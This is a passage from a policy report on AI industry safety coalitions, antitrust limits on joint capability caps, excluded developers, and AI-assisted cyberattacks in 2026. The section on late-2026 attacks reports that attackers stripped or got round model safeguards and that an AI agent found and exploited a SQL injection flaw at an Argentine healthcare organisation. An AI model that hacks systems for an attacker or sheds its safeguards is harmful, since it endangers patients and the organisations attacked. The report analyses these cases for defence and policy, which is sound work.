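Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. In the essay, he asked the US government to enable talks between developers by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not think companies had to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. These positions are compatible if the companies start with work that is clearly lawful, such as comparing safety tests. It would be legally unwise for them to agree on limits to how capable the next models may be without an exemption or new legislation.

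A waiver might also protect the companies less than Amodei hoped, because the Justice Department can promise not to sue but can't take away a subscriber's right to do so. Protection from subscribers' suits would require a law. The Defense Production Act already provides some protection by giving companies an antitrust defence when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervises. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

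Politicians and officials have responded coolly to the idea. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That report describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than Amodei's waiver for conversations. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks.

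Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more specific proposal on 30 November. They want developers to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

A limit that a company can exceed once its safeguards are judged adequate restricts competition less than a fixed ceiling, but much would depend on who judges them. If a committee of competitors could keep a rival's stronger model off the market, its members would have the same conflict of interest as the steel companies. Review by independent experts using published criteria would come closer to the kind of safety standard the Supreme Court approved of in 1988. But the experts would still be enforcing an agreement between rivals to delay better products, so the developers would face a serious risk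 of losing in court.

### Can safety justify less competition?

Developers would probably defend a common limit by arguing that competition pushes them to move faster than is safe. Executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement in July that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This is a plausible description of the industry, but there is precedent against using it as a defence under Section 1.

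In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument because the rule of reason doesn't allow companies to argue that competition itself is harmful. If judges treat AI the same way, developers could not justify an agreement to slow down by showing that racing is dangerous.

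In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one antitrust expert cites this case as a reason not to let agencies balance lost competition against safety. The Chamber, a business lobby group, asked its panel whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI capabilities need special protection. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another wanted regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown that their incentives did not lead them to keep AI safe.

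The U.S. Chamber of Commerce quotes seven answers without naming the experts or saying how many responded, so the answers are useful for showing a range of professional opinion but not how common each view is. The experts' preference for guidance is sensible for safety tests and threat data, where companies mainly need to know how to stay within the law. The agencies have been slow to provide it. They withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to a comment from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. They asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

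Guidance from the antitrust agencies would offer less protection to an agreement limiting capability, because the agencies cannot change Supreme Court precedent. If the danger is serious enough to justify slower progress, the developers' safest course is to persuade Congress to set the limit or authorise one. They can lobby together without violating antitrust law. Legislators can also weigh deaths from a misused model against the benefits of a more capable one, which a judge in an antitrust case is poorly placed to do.

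### What shared membership proves in court

Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all take part in the five initiatives counted earlier. By itself, this proves only that they had opportunities to make an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that a complaint under Section 1 of the Sherman Act must contain facts that suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough alone. Companies often behave alike because they face the same costs, customers and dangers.

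Membership matters more when the body itself makes the decision. If an association's members vote to exclude a product, a plaintiff can point to the vote as the agreement, but must still show that the agreement harmed competition. In *Consolidated Metal Products, Inc. v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a federal appeals court held that an unjustified refusal to certify a product does not by itself violate Section 1.

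An AI developer that was refused a safety certificate would need to show that the certificate mattered to buyers and that the refusal weakened competition across the market. It might show that large banks had stopped buying uncertified models, that its competitors had voted on its application, and that the certifying body had approved similar models from its own founders. Without such evidence, a court could see the refusal as a mistaken opinion that buyers were free to ignore.

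The best evidence of a secret agreement would be messages or minutes in which companies exchanged promises. Conduct can also be evidence if it makes sense for a company only when its rivals do the same. Suppose three developers each finish a model and then, a week after a meeting, all postpone its release by six months. They may have agreed to wait, or they may all have learned at the meeting that the models shared a dangerous flaw. An email from one executive asking whether the others would also wait would suggest an agreement. If a developer had found the flaw in its own tests and recorded its decision to delay before the meeting, it would have good evidence that it acted alone.

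## Who is missing, and whether it matters

Organisers announce who has joined an initiative, but almost never say whom they invited or turned away. For most absent organisations, the published rules show whether they could have joined, but readers can only guess why they didn't.

Staying outside can deprive an organisation of a say in rules that affect it, or leave somebody's computers easier to attack. These harms don't always occur together. A hospital with no vote in CoSAI can't influence CoSAI's guidance, but it is as safe as a member if its suppliers fix their software and it installs the fixes.

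### Excluded, unwilling or never asked

Chinese developers have the fewest ways to join. Anthropic doesn't sell its models to companies under Chinese ownership, so none of them could have become a Glasswing partner. The Frontier Model Forum has announced no such rule, but three of its members reportedly use it to stop Chinese laboratories from copying their models. In written testimony for a House hearing in April 2026, Kyle Chan said American AI companies were working together against such copying, mainly by sharing information. A Chinese laboratory that took part in that sharing could read the warnings about its own accounts. No Chinese developer is known to have applied.

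CoSAI is more open. Huawei, which trains its own models, has a seat on the governing board, even though the US Commerce Department added the company to its Entity List in 2019. The list restricts exports to the companies on it. Zhipu, which develops GLM 5.2, is also listed and could presumably join CoSAI on the same terms.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is on none of the five founding lists. It has cooperated in other ways, helping to found the Open Secure AI Alliance and agreeing to let the US government test its models. It may have trouble meeting the Forum's safety requirements, given how it released Grok 4. But neither SpaceXAI nor the Forum has disclosed whether the company ever applied.

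The Forum's capability requirement excludes most smaller developers. CoSAI's rules do not, and Cohere was one of its founders. Mistral, the best-known French developer, was not a founder, and there is no public sign that anyone invited it to be one. It later joined the alliance.

Volunteer maintainers are missing partly because membership lists record organisations, and most volunteers don't belong to one. Foundations stand in for them, as the Rust Foundation does in Akrites. Anthropic also invited maintainers to apply for access to its model. So maintainers have been asked to take part in the work much more often than in the decisions.

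No hospital, power company or water company appears on the five founding lists either. CoSAI and Akrites have no published rule excluding them, but Akrites expects each member to supply at least one engineer, which few small hospitals could spare. Anthropic added some healthcare, power and water organisations to Glasswing in June 2026.

The Forum admits only companies, so its rules exclude civil society groups. This matters for privacy because members may share users' prompts with one another, and no one on the board represents those users. CoSAI is more open to outsiders. Its *Mission and Scope* lists academics among the non-sponsors who can be given a seat on its technical steering committee.

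Only one of the 28 organisations on the founding lists, Canada's Cohere, has its headquarters outside the United States and Europe. CoSAI has since broadened somewhat by adding China's Huawei and Japan's Trend Micro. Glasswing's second round was also more international, though the US government's June ban briefly cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models.

### What wider bodies gained and lost

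The US government had already started an initiative with a much broader membership. In February 2024 NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department, launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium with more than 200 members, including universities, civil society groups, and state and local governments. VentureBeat named Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Cohere and Anthropic among the member companies.

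The members first met in person in December 2024, ten months later, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*. Membership grew to about 280. It is hard to tell what they accomplished. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out that NIST hasn't published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements.

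In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name, making it the NIST AI Consortium. Its new aims include promoting AI technology developed in the US, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). One of its six task groups covers chemical and biological security, but none is devoted to cybersecurity. MeriTalk reported that existing members didn't have to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope.

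The consortium let small organisations take part alongside Google and gave NIST a wide pool of expertise, but it didn't give the members control. When the consortium's purpose changed, a civil society group that had joined to work on safety could accept the new purpose or leave.

The government's testing agreements are much narrower. OpenAI and Anthropic announced theirs in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Experts from across the government may take part, and the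 agreements allow testing in classified settings.

With only five developers, the centre gets access that no broad consortium is known to have had. But its small membership also means that hospitals, software makers and civil society groups have no say in choosing the tests and no right to the findings.

The centre can also test some models without an agreement. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download. The centre's duties include looking for backdoors (hidden weaknesses that let someone control or misuse a system) in the AI of countries the US regards as adversaries. So a Chinese developer can stay out of every American initiative and still have its open models examined, though the centre can't make the developer fix them.

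**MOSAIC** is broad because its members are themselves groups. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) reports that it began on 21 April 2026 at an invitation-only forum in Arlington, Virginia. Its members announced it more widely in May. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources* (2026) reports that the Open Source Security Foundation has since joined. Its membership gives open-source software more direct representation.

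Companies often receive conflicting advice on AI security. One guide might define an "agent" as any model that uses tools, while another counts only systems that act without human approval. A company that follows both might not know which of its programs need extra controls. According to the Center for Internet Security, MOSAIC's first task was to simplify terminology and align existing guidance. OWASP's *MOSAIC* makes the coalition's roadmap and first meeting notes public, so outsiders can follow more of its work than they could of the NIST consortium's.

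MOSAIC's founders agreed that participants would remain fully independent and that they preferred light coordination to more committees. That probably made it easy for rival standards groups to join. But if two of them disagree about a definition, MOSAIC can't make either change it.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed their own AI safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed industry group. They promised to test their models for dangers, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. There is reason for caution about these promises, because the three Chinese companies that made the Seoul commitments had not published their promised frameworks by late 2025.

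The Chinese commitments cover developers that the American initiatives mostly miss, and developers can make them without joining a body run by competitors. But the commitments are voluntary, and they do little to protect people from models already released. Even if a company promises to test its next model better, anyone who has downloaded the previous one can keep using it.

### What attackers used in late 2026

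Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September 2026, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, however, three officials of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

The attackers targeted other people with software that security teams use to test their own defences. They combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). An API reseller sells access to a model that runs on someone else's servers.

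An open model may come from a developer outside every initiative, while resold access may well come from a member developer whose account checks have failed. The NCSC officials didn't say how many attacks used each, so their account can't show how much of the rise is due to developers outside the initiatives.

Eric Loui of CrowdStrike said that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI agents, and that even an easily available open model such as DeepSeek could become a powerful hacking tool with the right software around it. These were older models, he said, and "the safeguards are easy to overcome". In one case, an attacker told an agent to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a SQL injection flaw, which lets someone slip commands to a database through an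 ordinary input such as a search box.

Programmers have known how to prevent SQL injection for more than 20 years, so the Argentine organisation needed to fix the flaw more than it needed DeepSeek's developers to join a consortium. NCSC officials came to a similar conclusion about the attacks they had seen, writing that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice could prevent nearly all of them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks were also easy to detect because the tools make so many attempts, though future tools may be quieter.

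A US congressional report gives more reason to worry about the absent developers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China describe breaches at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese testing tool that ran at least partly on a DeepSeek model.

The committees also report that in September an American frontier developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits (working attacks that use a flaw) about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release only five months earlier. The unnamed developer competes with Zhipu, and the committees' Republican chairmen want tighter limits on Chinese models, so both have reasons to stress the danger. But NIST independently rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity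 so far. The committees estimate that removing its safeguards would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing.

If the comparison is right, Zhipu largely ended the head start that Anthropic had given its partners. Flaws the partners hadn't fixed by September were exposed to anyone who could run the model.

### Chinese models inside American companies

American businesses also use Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It could replace most of them easily, but one would take about six months to replace.

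Both companies told investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreement with them, which makes it difficult for the developers to warn them about security weaknesses. If Alibaba joined the Frontier Model Forum and learned of a serious weakness in Qwen, it could repair the next version. But protecting Airbnb's users would also require warning Airbnb, and Alibaba would have no customer record showing that Airbnb was running an old version.

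Airbnb could then do more than a customer of a closed model could, because it runs the model on servers in the US and can retrain it, put a filter in front of it or switch it off. The committees acknowledge that keeping the servers in the US makes it much less likely that customers' data will go to China. US hosting doesn't remove flaws or unwanted behaviour that the model learned in training.

The committees made 12 recommendations, including an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). That list would help Airbnb more than another developer's membership would, because a company can only act on a warning if it knows which models it runs. The committees also want to bar Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense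 of Democracies told Smalley that companies and utilities will ignore security to get a lower initial price.

The investigation documents wide use of Chinese models and a plausible risk, but the South Korean breaches it describes came from an attacker's use of such a model, so they are not evidence that using one harmed Airbnb or DoorDash.

### Which protections fail when one developer stays out

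Repairing software works no matter who built the attacker's model. A database patched against SQL injection resists it whether the attack comes from DeepSeek, Claude or a person. The scale of repair has also grown. The Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). But Johnson links some recent outages partly to the rush to install fixes.

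The missing groups that matter for this protection are maintainers and the hospitals and utilities that have to install the patches. Akrites can help when a maintainer is too busy to accept a fix, but somebody still has to publish it. A hospital that doesn't install the fix isn't protected by it. These groups don't need board seats to publish or install fixes, although a board that included them might notice sooner that a fix was impractical.

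Sharing jailbreaks gives partial protection. When six developers repair the same weakness, their customers are safer and attackers have fewer vulnerable hosted models to choose from, but an attacker can still move to a seventh developer or download an open model. The repair therefore protects well against someone who tries to trick a bank's chatbot into revealing account details, because that attacker has to use the model the bank chose, but less well against a criminal who wants help writing malware and will use any model that works.

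Withholding a dangerous model is the most fragile protection. If five developers restrict access to a capability and a sixth publishes it, everyone can have it. A shared limit on how capable models may become has the same weakness, and the five also give up sales. In both cases, one capable developer's absence can undo most of what the others do, though the time before it catches up still helps if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities.

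Getting that developer to join would not be enough. If Zhipu had joined CoSAI in 2024, it would have had a vote on guidance and perhaps a few engineers in the workstreams, but it could still have published the same model in 2026, because CoSAI doesn't limit what its sponsors release. Only a verifiable promise not to publish models above some level of danger would have changed the outcome. Companies would find that hard to agree on even within one country, and the Chinese and American governments would both have a say in an agreement between Chinese and American companies.

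The absence of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI from NVIDIA's alliance has a narrower effect, mostly limiting what the alliance can learn about incidents inside their models. Small developers outside the Forum also lose some protection because they hear about jailbreaks later. Civil society groups mainly lose representation, based on the evidence so far. Nobody has tied a successful attack to their absence, but the companies currently decide without them how much privacy to give up for better detection.

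### Do small groups share more?

Adding members can also weaken protection, because companies may withhold their most sensitive information from a larger group. A developer that finds a way to make its model explain how to build a weapon might tell five competitors under strict rules, but it probably wouldn't tell 280 organisations.

The risk of a leak rises quickly as more organisations receive a secret. Suppose each recipient has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it within a year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 6 percent with six recipients, 33 percent with 40, and 94 percent with 280. Real organisations differ in how careful they are, but even very careful ones add some risk.

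The best available evidence on whether the absences matter comes from comparing NIST's two arrangements. In one, five developers agreed to let the government test their models, sometimes before release and without the models' usual safeguards. No comparable access is known to have come through the other, a consortium of 280 members.

This is weak evidence for small groups of companies, though. Each developer gave its models to one government agency rather than to a handful of rivals. NIST set up the consortium to develop ways of measuring AI, so nobody expected members to give it unreleased models. The consortium also published so little about its work that valuable exchanges may have gone unnoticed. And a government can restrict a model's release, as the US government did in June 2026, which gives developers a stronger reason to cooperate than any consortium can.

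The Frontier Model Forum could provide a better test, because in February it planned to try sharing information with frontier companies that aren't members. If members sent fewer or vaguer warnings once outsiders could read them, that would be a reason to keep the group small. The test would require the Forum to publish how many warnings it handled before and during the trial.

Even if small groups do share more, that would justify keeping only some facts within them, and often only for a while. Akrites already plans to limit details of flaws to a few people until a fix is ready. A water company needs the fix but can do without the details. Jailbreaks are harder to handle this way, because a fix to one company's model doesn't repair anyone else's, and a small developer may need to see the prompt itself before it can protect its own model.
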